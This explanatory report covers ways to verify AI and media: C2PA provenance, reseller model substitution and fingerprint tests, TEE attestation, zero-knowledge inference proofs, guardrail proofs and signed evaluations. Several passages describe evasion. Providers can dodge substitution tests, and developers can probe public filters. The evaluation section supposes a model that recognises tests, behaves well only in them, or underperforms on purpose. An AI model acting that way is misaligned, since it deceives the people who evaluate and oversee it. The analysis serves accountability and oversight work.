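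Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne Ukraine, introduced a trial version of Content Credentials for photographs in 2026. The BBC's charity for international media paid for two cameras that sign their pictures, and the certificate authority SSL.com provided free certificates. One certificate covers the history of the file and another identifies the broadcaster as its publisher. Readers open the history by clicking a "cr" mark beside the picture.

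One of Suspilne's developers said that users "should not have to understand cryptography" to know whether they can trust an image, because algorithms under editorial supervision would check it for them. Sparing users the cryptography is sensible, given how poorly people do when they have to check for themselves, but editorial supervision hands the decision back to the editors. An algorithm can confirm that the picture came from Suspilne's camera, but readers who believe the report are trusting the journalists who chose the picture and wrote the caption.

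For broadcasters, the technology's main purpose has become proving that genuine footage is genuine, according to 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a report on an industry summit in Tokyo that October. The aim is an unbroken record from camera to viewer. In 2025, Sony released the first camcorder that supports the standard, and Adobe's Premiere can edit such footage, but newsrooms' specialist editing programs cannot. The record also stays unbroken only if broadcasters' archives, servers and encoders all preserve it.

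Lawmakers are also requiring marks on AI-generated material. The European Union's AI Act requires AI companies to mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that machines can detect, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this, with some exceptions. The version adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The Act does not prescribe C2PA, though Suspilne's partners present the standard as a way to comply. Later in August 2026, Masnick reported on the technology blog Techdirt that the rules had led Anthropic to watermark its models' text.

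Masnick also described a privacy risk raised by the human rights group WITNESS, which broadly supports the rules. For example, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that supports C2PA and enters her name, email address and country. She later sends a reporter secret footage of corporate wrongdoing, and the record in the file could identify her even though she has never used AI. Under C2PA's guidance, software must ask before recording personal information, but this protects her only if she understands the question and remembers her answer months later.

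California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, also set 2 August 2026 as its starting date. Large AI providers must embed hidden provenance data in the images, video and audio their systems create, and offer a free tool for detecting it. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must tell users when a file contains provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, and may not knowingly strip such data where keeping it is technically feasible. For cameras and phones first produced for sale from 2028, makers must offer buyers the option of embedding provenance data in the content the devices capture.

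## Proving which AI model answered and where it ran

An AI service usually tells users which model they are talking to, but the name alone doesn't prove which model answered. The company chooses a model for each request, and a cheaper one can answer most everyday questions well enough that few users would notice. Users also cannot see which computer handled their question or who could read it there.

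Professionals often know little more than laypeople. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where the public can compare chatbots. The site's operators cannot tell whether an answer from a proprietary model came from the model alone or whether other software changed the question or the answer along the way.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* why a provider might switch models. A customer may pay for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the provider runs a version with 70 billion. The provider may also quantise the model, storing each parameter less precisely to save memory. It may sometimes redirect requests only because the right model is overloaded.

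### How often the wrong model seems to answer

Substitution is easiest to detect with open-weight models, because anyone can download the original and compare its answers with a host's. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) tested 31 combinations of host and model, covering four Llama models, and 11 gave measurably different answers from Meta's original. They set their test to wrongly flag an honest host 5% of the time, so chance would explain only one or two of the 11. The differences do not prove fraud, since a host may have quantised the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in the settings. Still, some of the 11 gave answers further from the original's than a different model's would have been.

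*Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services running gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The best and worst were 4.8 points apart on a combined measure of quality and 9.5 points apart on a mathematics competition. The competition has only 30 questions, so the second gap is about three questions.

Resellers are a greater risk. They pass requests on to companies such as OpenAI and Google, often at a discount or for customers in countries those companies do not serve. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 resellers and found their web addresses in the code of 187 research papers, so some of those papers may report results for the wrong model. The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers with a "fingerprint" test, which finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not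 the advertised model. At two of the resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

Not all 11 look like attempts to save money. In four of them, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, so the reseller may have used whatever it had available. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the steepest fall in quality, even though the fingerprint test recognised it at all three resellers. It answered 84% of questions from a medical exam correctly through Google, but only about 37% through the resellers. A changed setting might explain this, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

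The newest study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with factual questions that the real models answer correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price were flagged as differing from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. This gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 pairs of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag, so a good result may soon be out of date.

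Wu and colleagues also compared how many tokens, or pieces of text, each service reported processing. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. At one of them, the researchers could confirm from their account balance that they had paid for the extra tokens. The reseller may have added hidden instructions to each request or just inflated the count, and a customer cannot tell which.

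### Judging a model by its answers

Asking a model for its name does not prove which model it is. When Cai and colleagues gave three models other than LLaMA the hidden instruction "You are LLaMA", most of the answers identified the model as LLaMA. Asking also rarely reveals whether someone has quantised the model.

Statistical tests instead compare patterns in models' answers. When asked to pick a number at random, a model picks some numbers more often than others, and these preferences differ between models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare a reseller with the official service. Suppose the official model picks 7 in 35 of 50 attempts and the reseller's model picks it in 20 of 50. If both were the same model, a gap this large would occur less than once in 100 tests. The method combines five such questions, and the 250 requests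 to the reseller cost less than five cents.

Gao and colleagues compare longer answers. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. If *S* is the average count, the difference between an official model *P* and a suspect *Q* is

*D* = *S*(*P*, *P*) + *S*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2*S*(*P*, *Q*).

Suppose two official answers typically agree in 12 places, and so do two suspect answers. If an official answer and a suspect one also typically agree in 12, then *D* = 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0, as it should be when both services run the same model. If they agree in only 9, then *D* = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether 6 is unusually large, the tester can mix all the answers, divide them at random into two piles and calculate *D* again. If only three of 1,000 random divisions give 6 or more, the two services probably differ. With about ten answers to each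 of 25 prompts, the test typically caught an altered model 77% of the time.

A careful cheat can get past such tests. Cai and colleagues found that when only a fifth of the answers came from a quantised model, Gao's method flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. They also trained software to tell a quantised model's text from the original's, but it did no better than guessing. A dishonest provider could also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the real model.

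Honest providers can also fail these tests. Miao and colleagues found that small changes to a model's instructions or settings could trigger an alarm when the model was the same. Cai and colleagues removed the randomness from two models and put 100 questions to several hosts and to their own copies. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because the hardware and software differed.

The tests also need a reference, and for a proprietary model the only one is the developer's own service. The tests can therefore show that a reseller's service differs from OpenAI's, but not that OpenAI is running the model it names. Gao's method could still reveal whether a service has changed over time.

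### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation avoids these problems because it identifies the software directly instead of inferring it from the answers. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the owner's operating system. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, describe the general method. For a private chat with an AI model, it could work like this:

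1. The server loads its software into the TEE, and the hardware hashes it. This hash is the measurement.
2. The user's device sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip produces a report with the measurement, the random number and a public key whose secret half exists only inside the TEE. It signs the report with a key that the hardware protects.
4. The user's device traces the signature through a chain of certificates to the chip maker's root of trust.
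5. It compares the measurement with the value that the software's publisher says to expect.
6. It makes sure that the report contains the random number it sent. This prevents the operator from replaying an old report after changing the software.
7. If everything matches, it encrypts the question with the public key from the report, so that only the software in the TEE can read it.

If the hardware works as intended, an operator who controls the network and everything on the machine outside the TEE still cannot forge the report. The speed penalty can be small. When Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on an Nvidia chip, the TEE reduced total output by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request.

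A matching measurement shows that the expected software is running, but not that the software is any good. If the software is designed to keep a copy of every chat, its measurement will still match. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for programs that fetch information from the web. Trusted hardware can prove that a weather forecast came from a particular site, but not that the forecast is right.

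The largest models also exceed the memory of a single TEE, and providers spread them across many chips, according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers propose spot checks instead. The provider runs the model on ordinary hardware and commits to hashes of its intermediate results. The customer later picks a few sections of the calculation, and a TEE repeats them to see whether the results match. If the provider tampered with 1% of the sections, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of catching it. A provider that ran a different model would probably fail the first check. However, the customer learns the result only afterwards and gains no privacy, because the original calculation took place outside the TEE.

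### What a signed model file adds

The software that runs a model is often separate from the files that contain its parameters. If the measurement covers only the software, the operator could load any model into it. The software therefore has to hash the model's files and include the hash in the attestation, and the user's device needs to have the expected hash to compare against.

A signature from the model's publisher can supply that value. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for this. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs a list of the hashes, either with the publisher's own key or through Sigstore.

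The signature helps someone who downloads a model, as with other software, but customers of an online service can't use it by itself because they never receive the files. Combined with remote attestation, it can show that a TEE loaded exactly the model that the publisher signed. A quantised copy would then fail the check even if nobody could tell its answers from the original's.

This could also work for proprietary models, since a company can publish a model's hash without revealing its parameters. Jin and colleagues assume that providers will do so. But outsiders who cannot examine the model know only that it is the one the company calls by a certain name. If the company sells a weaker model under that name, it can sign that model and every check will pass. A signature also doesn't show what happened in training, such as whether somebody planted a back door.

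### Everyone a private chat depends on

Suppose Maya asks a health app's chatbot whether she can take two medicines together. The app maker runs an open-weight model in a TEE on computers it rents from a cloud company. Her phone completes all the steps above, and the app shows a badge that reads "Private and verified", though Maya has never heard of most of the parties she is relying on.

| Party | What Maya relies on it for | How it could fail her |
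|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | A TEE that keeps others out, and signing keys that stay secret | A thief with a key signs reports for any software |
| Cloud operator | Guarding the machines against physical attack | An employee attaches a device that reads the memory |
| App maker | An app that checks the report and sends nothing if the check fails | The app shows the badge without checking anything |
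| Publisher of the expected measurement | Approving only software that keeps its promises | It approves a version that stores her questions |
| Outside inspectors | Reading the source code and confirming that it produces the expected measurement | Nobody looks, or they miss a flaw |

Her phone's maker belongs on the list too, because a compromised phone could read her question before the app encrypts it.

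Remote attestation is meant to spare Maya from trusting the cloud operator, but it only partly does. In 2025, several research teams published attacks that let someone with physical access to a server defeat the protections of widely used TEEs. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed their products to withstand such attacks. The mathematics behind attestation has also become less certain. Intel's attestation reports have relied on signatures on P-256, the curve that Chrome plans to stop accepting from certificate authorities. Anyone who could compute the secret key behind such a signature could forge a report without touching the machine.

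It can also be unclear who should publish the expected measurement. In *Can Attestation Follow in the Footsteps of TLS?*, Scott gives the example of a company that runs the file-sharing program Nextcloud on Amazon's computers. Nextcloud's developers, the company, or a firm that repackages the program with extra features could publish the expected value, and each might get a different hash for what users think of as the same software. In Maya's case, the app maker would probably publish the value itself, so it would be vouching for its own software and the outside inspectors would be her only independent protection.

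Even if all of them do their jobs, the attestation shows only that certain software and a certain model handled her question inside a TEE. She could easily take "verified" to mean that somebody has checked the medical advice.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing

Apple announced the best-known service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. When an iPhone cannot handle an AI request itself, it can send the request to Apple's servers, which use Apple's chips. Apple designed the servers to delete the data after answering, and gave its staff no way to log in remotely and look at a request.

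Before sending anything, the phone checks that the servers are running software whose measurement appears in a public transparency log. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, then sends it through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. An attacker who has taken over one server therefore can't easily steer a particular person's requests to it.

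Apple promised to publish every version of the server software it uses within 90 days of logging it. In October 2024 it added a security guide, the source code of some components and a tool for running the server software on a Mac. It also offered up to $1 million to anyone who broke the system's protections. These measures let researchers examine much more of Apple's servers than companies usually allow. A harmful version could still run for weeks before researchers could study it, but its hash would already be in the log, so Apple couldn't later deny that it had existed.

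Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp, called Private Processing, in April 2025. One of its first uses was summarising unread messages, which would otherwise break WhatsApp's promise that only the people in a chat can read the messages.

| | Private Cloud Compute, as Apple described it in 2024 | Private Processing, as Meta described it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the chips | Apple | AMD and Nvidia |
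| Who runs the servers | Apple | Meta |
| Where the expected measurements are | A public log run by Apple | A log run by an outside company |
| What outsiders can inspect | Server software, and the source code of some components | Server software, and the source code of some components |
| What the user sees | Usually nothing, but the settings offer a report of requests sent to the servers | An optional AI feature that the user switches on |

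Apple fills four of the five roles in Maya's table, since it makes the chips, runs the servers, writes the phone's software and publishes the measurements. If Apple acted in bad faith, its signatures alone would not protect users, who would depend on the log and the people who study it. Meta's users have an additional safeguard because Meta cannot sign a hardware report on AMD's behalf. But Meta has physical access to the servers, which the attacks of 2025 required.

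Neither company expects users to check a measurement. If Apple's check fails, the phone doesn't send the request. This design is sensible, given how poorly people fared with safety numbers, but it also means iPhone owners have little reason to know the check exists, or to notice if another company's "private" AI service lacks one.

### What people understand about TEEs

McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, tested whether a short text can explain a TEE to laypeople. They surveyed a total of 966 US adults in two online surveys; only 7% had heard of TEEs. Participants imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart home device that would store their personal data in the cloud, protected by a TEE. In half of the scenarios, the data would also help develop AI.

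The first survey, with 469 people, compared 12 explanations. Each began by describing the TEE as hardware, as something to trust, or in general terms. A second sentence explained the protection in technical or plain language. Half the explanations also named a specific threat that a TEE prevents. Participants then answered ten true-or-false questions.

Participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about what a TEE does, but only 71.5% of those about its limits. Guessing would get 50% right, so if people either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about 73% of the answers on protections and 43% of those on limits. Plain language and a specific threat helped most, but mainly with questions the text had already answered. For example, 87.2% knew that the research or development team could access their data, but only 57.2% realised that the same team could steal it for personal gain.

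None of the explanations made people noticeably more willing to take part. Depending on the scenario, 20% to 22.4% were definitely willing, and 50.4% to 55.7% said maybe. Between 24% and 28.3% thought their data would be completely safe, and most of the others thought it would be somewhat safe.

In the second survey, 497 people saw either a plain explanation or no explanation. Some also received an FAQ on how TEEs work and how anyone can know they are working. The FAQ improved answers about protections but made some answers about limits worse. It seems to have reassured people more than it informed them. Among those who had to view it, 75% thought their data would be completely or mostly safe, compared with 64.1% of those who had no FAQ.

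That difference was statistically significant in only one of the four scenarios. Across both surveys, the researchers calculated 72 effects of explanations or FAQs on willingness and felt safety. Three were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. The surveys could have missed modest effects, but they give little reason to think a better paragraph about TEEs would persuade doubtful customers.

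The participants' comments suggest why. Many worried about hackers, past data breaches or people with legitimate access to their data, and a TEE does not solve all of these problems. Some disliked the word "trusted" in the name. McCall and colleagues conclude that decisions about TEEs are best left to experts.

Musale and Lee (2023) had more encouraging results in an earlier study, *Trust TEE?*. They asked 1,049 American adults how acceptable they would find various uses of data from a smart camera or speaker. About half watched a video in which a TEE protected the data, and the rest watched one without a TEE. The first group was significantly more comfortable, especially with products from small companies. The TEE made no difference to their views on consent, recording other people or keeping data forever. McCall and colleagues report that participants in this study who understood TEEs were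 also more comfortable with some uses, such as data collection that the company had told them about.

The two results may differ partly because Musale and Lee asked people to imagine that they already owned the device, while McCall and colleagues asked whether they would buy it or join the study. The link between understanding and comfort is weak evidence that explanations work. Musale and Lee measured understanding with three true-or-false questions, and one in eight people would get all three right by guessing. People who understood the video may also have already been more comfortable with technology.

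*Building trust in remote attestation through transparency* (Linsner, Demuth and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 35 participants watched an attestation take place, using a phone app to check a smart speaker's software. The phone and speaker communicated by sound so that users could tell which device was answering. Participants trusted the process more when the app explained what was happening. Better understanding may well have contributed to this, but a fake app could play the same sounds and show the same explanations.

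Scott would like users to see a sign that attestation is active, like the padlock in a browser. The padlock's history suggests that many people would take such a sign as approval of the company or its answers. He also proposes that app stores let only attested apps run on phones in a high-security mode. Companies would then have a reason to adopt attestation, and the phone would do the checking, much as Chrome rejects a certificate that is missing from the public logs.

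## Proving that an AI evaluation or safety filter was run

An evaluation is a test of an AI model, such as a set of dangerous requests that it should refuse. AI companies publish the scores, but outsiders can seldom repeat the test when a company keeps its model's parameters secret. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, note that such results have to be taken at face value. Outsiders also have to take a company's word that it ran a safety filter on its own servers. An attestation can show that a particular model got a particular score, or that a filter checked a particular reply.

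### What a signed result ties together

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed record containing the score and hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions. Changing any of these entries later would invalidate the signature.

| Part of the record | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model | Presenting another model's score as this one's | What instructions and tools surround the model in use |
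| Hash of the test | Swapping in easier questions | Whether the questions are any good |
| Score | Inventing or improving the figure | How well the figure predicts ordinary use |
| Time | Passing off an old result as new | What has changed since |

An entry in a transparency log proves that the test took place before the entry was made. To prove that the test took place after a certain date, the record must also include something nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number the auditor picked that day.

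### Running the test in a TEE

The company doesn't want to hand its model to the auditor. The auditor doesn't want to hand over the questions either, because the company could train the model on them. Schnabl's team gets around this by having both send their secrets to a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected hardware that also serves private AI chats:

1. The TEE starts from published software and proves this to the company and the auditor by remote attestation.
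2. The company encrypts its model so that only the TEE can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
3. The TEE decrypts and hashes everything, and runs the test in a closed-off area so that neither the model nor the test program can tamper with the record.
4. It signs the hashes and one overall score, and publishes them in a transparency log.
5. When a customer later opens a chat, a TEE loads the model, confirms that its hash matches the log, and signs each answer together with the question and the score.

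The fifth step matters most to customers, because a score is of little use to them if a different model answers their questions.

For their prototype, the researchers rented TEEs from Amazon and tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts for each of three tests and compared the results with those from the unquantised model on an ordinary AI chip.

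| | Quantised model in the TEE | Original model on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of its summaries to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

Using Amazon's TEE cost about 48 times as much as using the AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues report a figure of 21.7 times, but that is for an ordinary processor without a TEE. Most of the extra cost arises because Amazon's TEE could not use AI chips. The researchers expect a TEE that can use them to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. That estimate may be too high for a small model, since Cai's team lost at most 15% of output with an Nvidia chip's TEE.

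The quantised model has a different hash from the original, so its score doesn't automatically apply to the model that customers use. The researchers' solution is to have a TEE do the quantising and attest that the smaller model came from the original. The company can then rely on the smaller model's test when it serves the original. However, the attestation doesn't prove that the two models behave similarly. Here they scored 7.5 points apart on general knowledge, partly because of other differences in the set-up.

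Everyone also has to trust Amazon, which designed the TEE and owns the building it sits in. The same test could be run on hardware from several makers, so that readers can rely on whichever maker they trust. But then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model and the questions.

### Proving a model's output with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, a value calculated from the parameters *W* that binds the company to them without revealing them. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, it then proves the statement "I know parameters *W* that match the commitment, and running the model with them on *x* gives *y*."

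It may seem that nobody could check this without running the model again. But language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking a multiplication is much easier than doing it. Suppose a company claims that *A* × *B* = *D*, where each table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Working out *D* in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of 5,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether

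*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *D* × *r*,

which takes only 75 million. If even one entry of *D* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. When the arithmetic works with remainders after division by a prime number near two billion, as some of these systems do, a wrong *D* passes at most once in two billion attempts.

Real proofs apply related tests to every step of the model's calculation. They take the random numbers from a hash of the company's claims, as Helios does for its shuffles, so the company cannot choose numbers that would let a false claim pass. The checker tests the proof against the commitment and never sees the tables. The company also mixes in random values that hide the parameters, to make the proof zero-knowledge.

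South and colleagues used such proofs for evaluations in 2024. The company proves each answer in a test and publishes either all of these proofs or a further proof of only the final score. The second option keeps the answers private but can hide a problem. For example, a facial recognition system may be accurate overall but much less accurate for darker faces, and only someone with the individual answers could find that out.

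Their method was far too slow for a real chatbot. Proving a single token from a language model with 250,000 parameters, which was tiny even then, took 2,781 seconds, so proving a 100-token reply would have taken one machine more than three days. As late as August 2026, Allen and colleagues described the technology for large models as "early-stage infrastructure".

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. One is FlashProve, from Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its main figures. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the other system.

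| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion | Qwen models with about 32 billion parameters |
| Overhead of proving | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the parameters | Yes | No |

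The overheads are not directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is a fast commercial-style service and Sable's is its developer's own software. Sable suits only models whose parameters are already public. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model's parameters.

This time and expense is much more manageable for an evaluation than for everyday chats, because the company has to prove a test only once. Sable takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents to prove the answer to a request of 4,096 tokens, so proving 1,000 such answers would take one chip about 26 hours and cost $64. To connect the score to later chats without proving all of them, South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge the company to prove an answer afterward, either at random or when something looks odd.

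Solberg, who developed a rival system, says that a FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply by default. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. Anyone can look this up in FlashProve's published code.

Both systems also replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary AI chips round their results in ways that vary slightly from run to run. Sable's version of one Qwen model produced the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. FlashProve's differed from the original in 6.8% of cases on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. A proof of the whole-number version's score therefore applies to the model customers use only if the company serves them that version.

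Song (2026) makes this objection in *FlashProve-Next* and proposes proving random samples of what the normal chips did. But the sampling has to tolerate some error, and at the default setting a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit from about half to a tenth requires 6.6 times as many samples, which increases the proving work roughly in proportion.

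Even the guarantee that a cryptographic proof establishes what it is supposed to is incomplete. FlashProve's developers used the proof checker Lean to prove their protocol correct, but Pogorelec reports that they won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare the three by hand.

### A filter that proves it ran

Safety filters, or guardrails, are a simpler case because the filter can be public even if the rest of the system is secret. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a working example around OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can plan tasks, use tools and answer messages for its owner.

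Suppose Leo asks a bot on the messaging app Telegram for advice. Its developer claims that every reply goes through Llama Guard 3, a public filter that sorts messages into safe and unsafe, but won't reveal the bot's instructions. The proof works like this:

1. The developer loads a public program into a TEE. The program contains the code that applies the filter, and the hardware takes its measurement.
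2. The developer then adds the private agent. The measurement doesn't include it, so it stays secret.
3. Leo's question goes to the public program, which passes it to the agent and applies the filter before releasing a reply.
4. The TEE signs a report with the measurement and a hash of the question and reply. This takes about 98 milliseconds.
5. Leo's software checks the signature and the measurement, and hashes the messages he sees to make sure they match the report. This takes about 5 milliseconds.

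The 5 milliseconds include only the computer's time. Leo first has to ask the bot for the report, find a program that can check it, and get the expected measurement from someone who has built the public code. He could do all this himself, but most people would need Telegram to do it for them.

Jin and colleagues report an average slowdown of 34%, but their four measurements range from 25% to 38% and have a simple average of 30%. With the safety filter, a reply took about 3.4 seconds instead of 2.5, which few users would mind. The computer cost 18.5 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 a month instead of $8. Many small businesses could still afford that.

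The researchers also simulated 210 attempts at cheating. They changed a line of the filter's code ten times, a byte of the signed report 100 times and the reply shown to the user 100 times. The check caught every one. This confirms that the software works as designed, but hashes and signatures are bound to catch attacks like these. The tests didn't include a physical attack on the TEE or an agent that breaks out of the public program. Jin and colleagues suggest guarding against such an agent by letting developers add only written instructions, not code.

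The experiment had another gap, because Llama Guard 3 did not run in the TEE. The public program sent each message to it through OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many models. The signed report proves that the program requested the filter's verdict, but Leo has to trust that the service used the right filter. Resellers seem to supply the wrong model often enough to make this a real weakness. Running the filter in the TEE would remove it but would be slower, since Schnabl's team managed fewer than two tokens per second with a model of the same size.

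### How much a filter that ran is worth

Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.56 on unsafe content in this experiment. F1 combines two measures. Precision, here 0.59, is the share of flagged messages that really were unsafe. Recall, here 0.54, is the share of unsafe messages that the filter flagged. Then

F1 = 2 × (0.59 × 0.54) / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56.

The filter passed 46% of the unsafe messages and 89% of the safe ones. The published figures imply that about 22% of all the messages were unsafe, compared with 13% of those the filter passed. So the proof gives Leo some evidence that the reply is safe, but doesn't establish that it is.

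The filter has to be public for the proof to work, so a dishonest developer can test harmful replies on a private copy until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while misleading its users. They write that the proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". Several of them work for Sahara AI, the company that published the software, so the warning goes against their commercial interest.

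Jin and colleagues expect that casual users like Leo will not judge the quality of a filter themselves and will rely on "community judgment", formed through research, shared tests and deliberate attempts to break the filters. This is probably right, and it means that Leo, like Goldman's novice, has to work out which experts to believe. To decide whether Llama Guard 3 is a good choice, he would learn more from independent tests than from its popularity, and a published miss rate of 46% is better evidence than any number of recommendations.

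### From a genuine score to a safe model

Evaluations have the same problem. South and colleagues say that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A company could sign every score honestly and still give a false impression of its model.

**The test may be weak.** Schnabl's 2.4% for toxic outputs is 12 out of 500 prompts. If those prompts were a random sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.1%. Even a perfect score on 500 prompts would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, which is 6,000 failures in a million conversations. But the prompts are not a random sample of what users will ask, and someone who wants to cause harm will look for questions the test left out.

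**The model may have seen the questions.** A public test's questions can end up in the training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Keeping the questions encrypted in a TEE prevents this, but the public then sees only their hash and can't tell whether they are any good. In Schnabl's design, the auditor shows them only to regulators. A layperson therefore has to choose between a test that outsiders can examine and one that the company couldn't prepare for. Cryptography might eventually ease that choice. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its training data and model and later proves facts about them. An auditor might use it to check whether the test questions were in the data, but proving anything about training is much harder than proving that a model gave a particular answer.

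**The company may publish only its best results.** Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 500 questions, and its answers vary from run to run. If the company runs the test 20 times, the best score will typically be about 92.5%, and the company can publish it with a valid signature. It could also run 20 different tests and publish only the most flattering one. A log that recorded the start of every test, along with the model's hash, would reveal that results had been withheld. But unless the questions were secret, the company could still run the test unlogged on its own computers first.

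**Something may change after the test.** New parameters produce a new hash, so a customer's software can detect a retrained model. It can't detect new instructions, new tools or a weaker filter around the same model unless the attestation covers those too. Even a harmless update to the parameters changes the hash, so the attested score no longer applies. A company that improves its model weekly has to repeat the test weekly or let customers use a model without a score. A score can also become outdated when nothing in the system changes, because people discover new ways to get around a model's refusals.

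**A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave differently in each.** Schnabl and colleagues mention the related problem of models deliberately underperforming in an evaluation, which might hide a dangerous ability. In a test of refusals, the worry is instead that the model behaves better than it would with real users.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 15% of the others. The evaluation would measure a misbehaviour rate of 3% (20% × 15%). With real users, who rarely look like testers, the rate could be close to 15%. An attestation would not reveal this difference, because the recorded results would be correct.

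Proofs of individual answers could help a little here. Pogorelec notes that outside evaluators cannot currently confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves. If replies to customers came with proofs, evaluators could mix their test questions with everyday requests from ordinary customer accounts and still show which model had answered. The model would then have fewer signs that it was being tested.

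### What such proofs are good for

A signed score is still useful. At present a company can invent a result, test a special version of its model or quietly switch the filter off, and outsiders may never find out. Attestations make the first two much harder and the third easy to detect. Schnabl and colleagues point out that they also catch honest mistakes, such as mixing up two sets of results or releasing the wrong version.

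Specialists can build on this because they know what to ask next. A regulator that can rely on the number can spend its time on the quality of the test. Schnabl's team imagines a court establishing after an accident that the model driving a car was the one that had passed its audit. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs could help verify whether companies comply with requirements on the pace of AI development. In all of these uses, the public relies on someone with training to interpret the attestation.

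### A label for Leo

If Telegram checked the signed report for Leo, it would still have to tell him the result in a line or so. It could truthfully say "Guardrail verified", but not "Verified safe". Leo could still take the label as a judgement of the advice, just as readers of news sites took a label on a picture as a judgement of the whole article.

A truthful label needs to name what happened and how much it is worth:

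> The Llama Guard 3 filter passed this reply. In one test, it missed 46% of unsafe messages.

The label's first sentence is fully justified only if the filter runs in the TEE. With the experiment's set-up, the label would have to say that a service reported that the filter passed the reply. The second sentence comes from Jin's experiment, not the signed report, but an attestable audit of the filter could supply a signed figure. Telegram would have to display the label outside the chat, where the bot's developer couldn't imitate it.

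The label doesn't indicate whether the advice is correct, which is probably what Leo most wants to know. Adding "This does not mean the advice is right" would make the label clearer but longer, and Google's researchers found that it is hard to make browser warnings both brief and complete.

Few developers would volunteer to show the 46% figure. A bot with no filter would show no number beside its replies and might look safer than Leo's. Telegram could avoid this by labelling those bots too: "The developer has not shown that any safety filter checked this reply."

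## Audits and certificates of AI companies and systems

A signed test score records what a computer did. An audit report also records what somebody thought of it. If an auditor signs the sentence "We found no serious weakness in this company's safeguards", the signature doesn't show how good the work was. That depends on choices that the auditor made or accepted:

| Choice | An easy audit | A demanding audit |
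|---|---|---|
| Scope | The chatbot that the public uses | Also the models that only employees use, the company's security and how it decides what to release |
| Access | A week with the public product | Internal records, staff and a version of the model without its filters |
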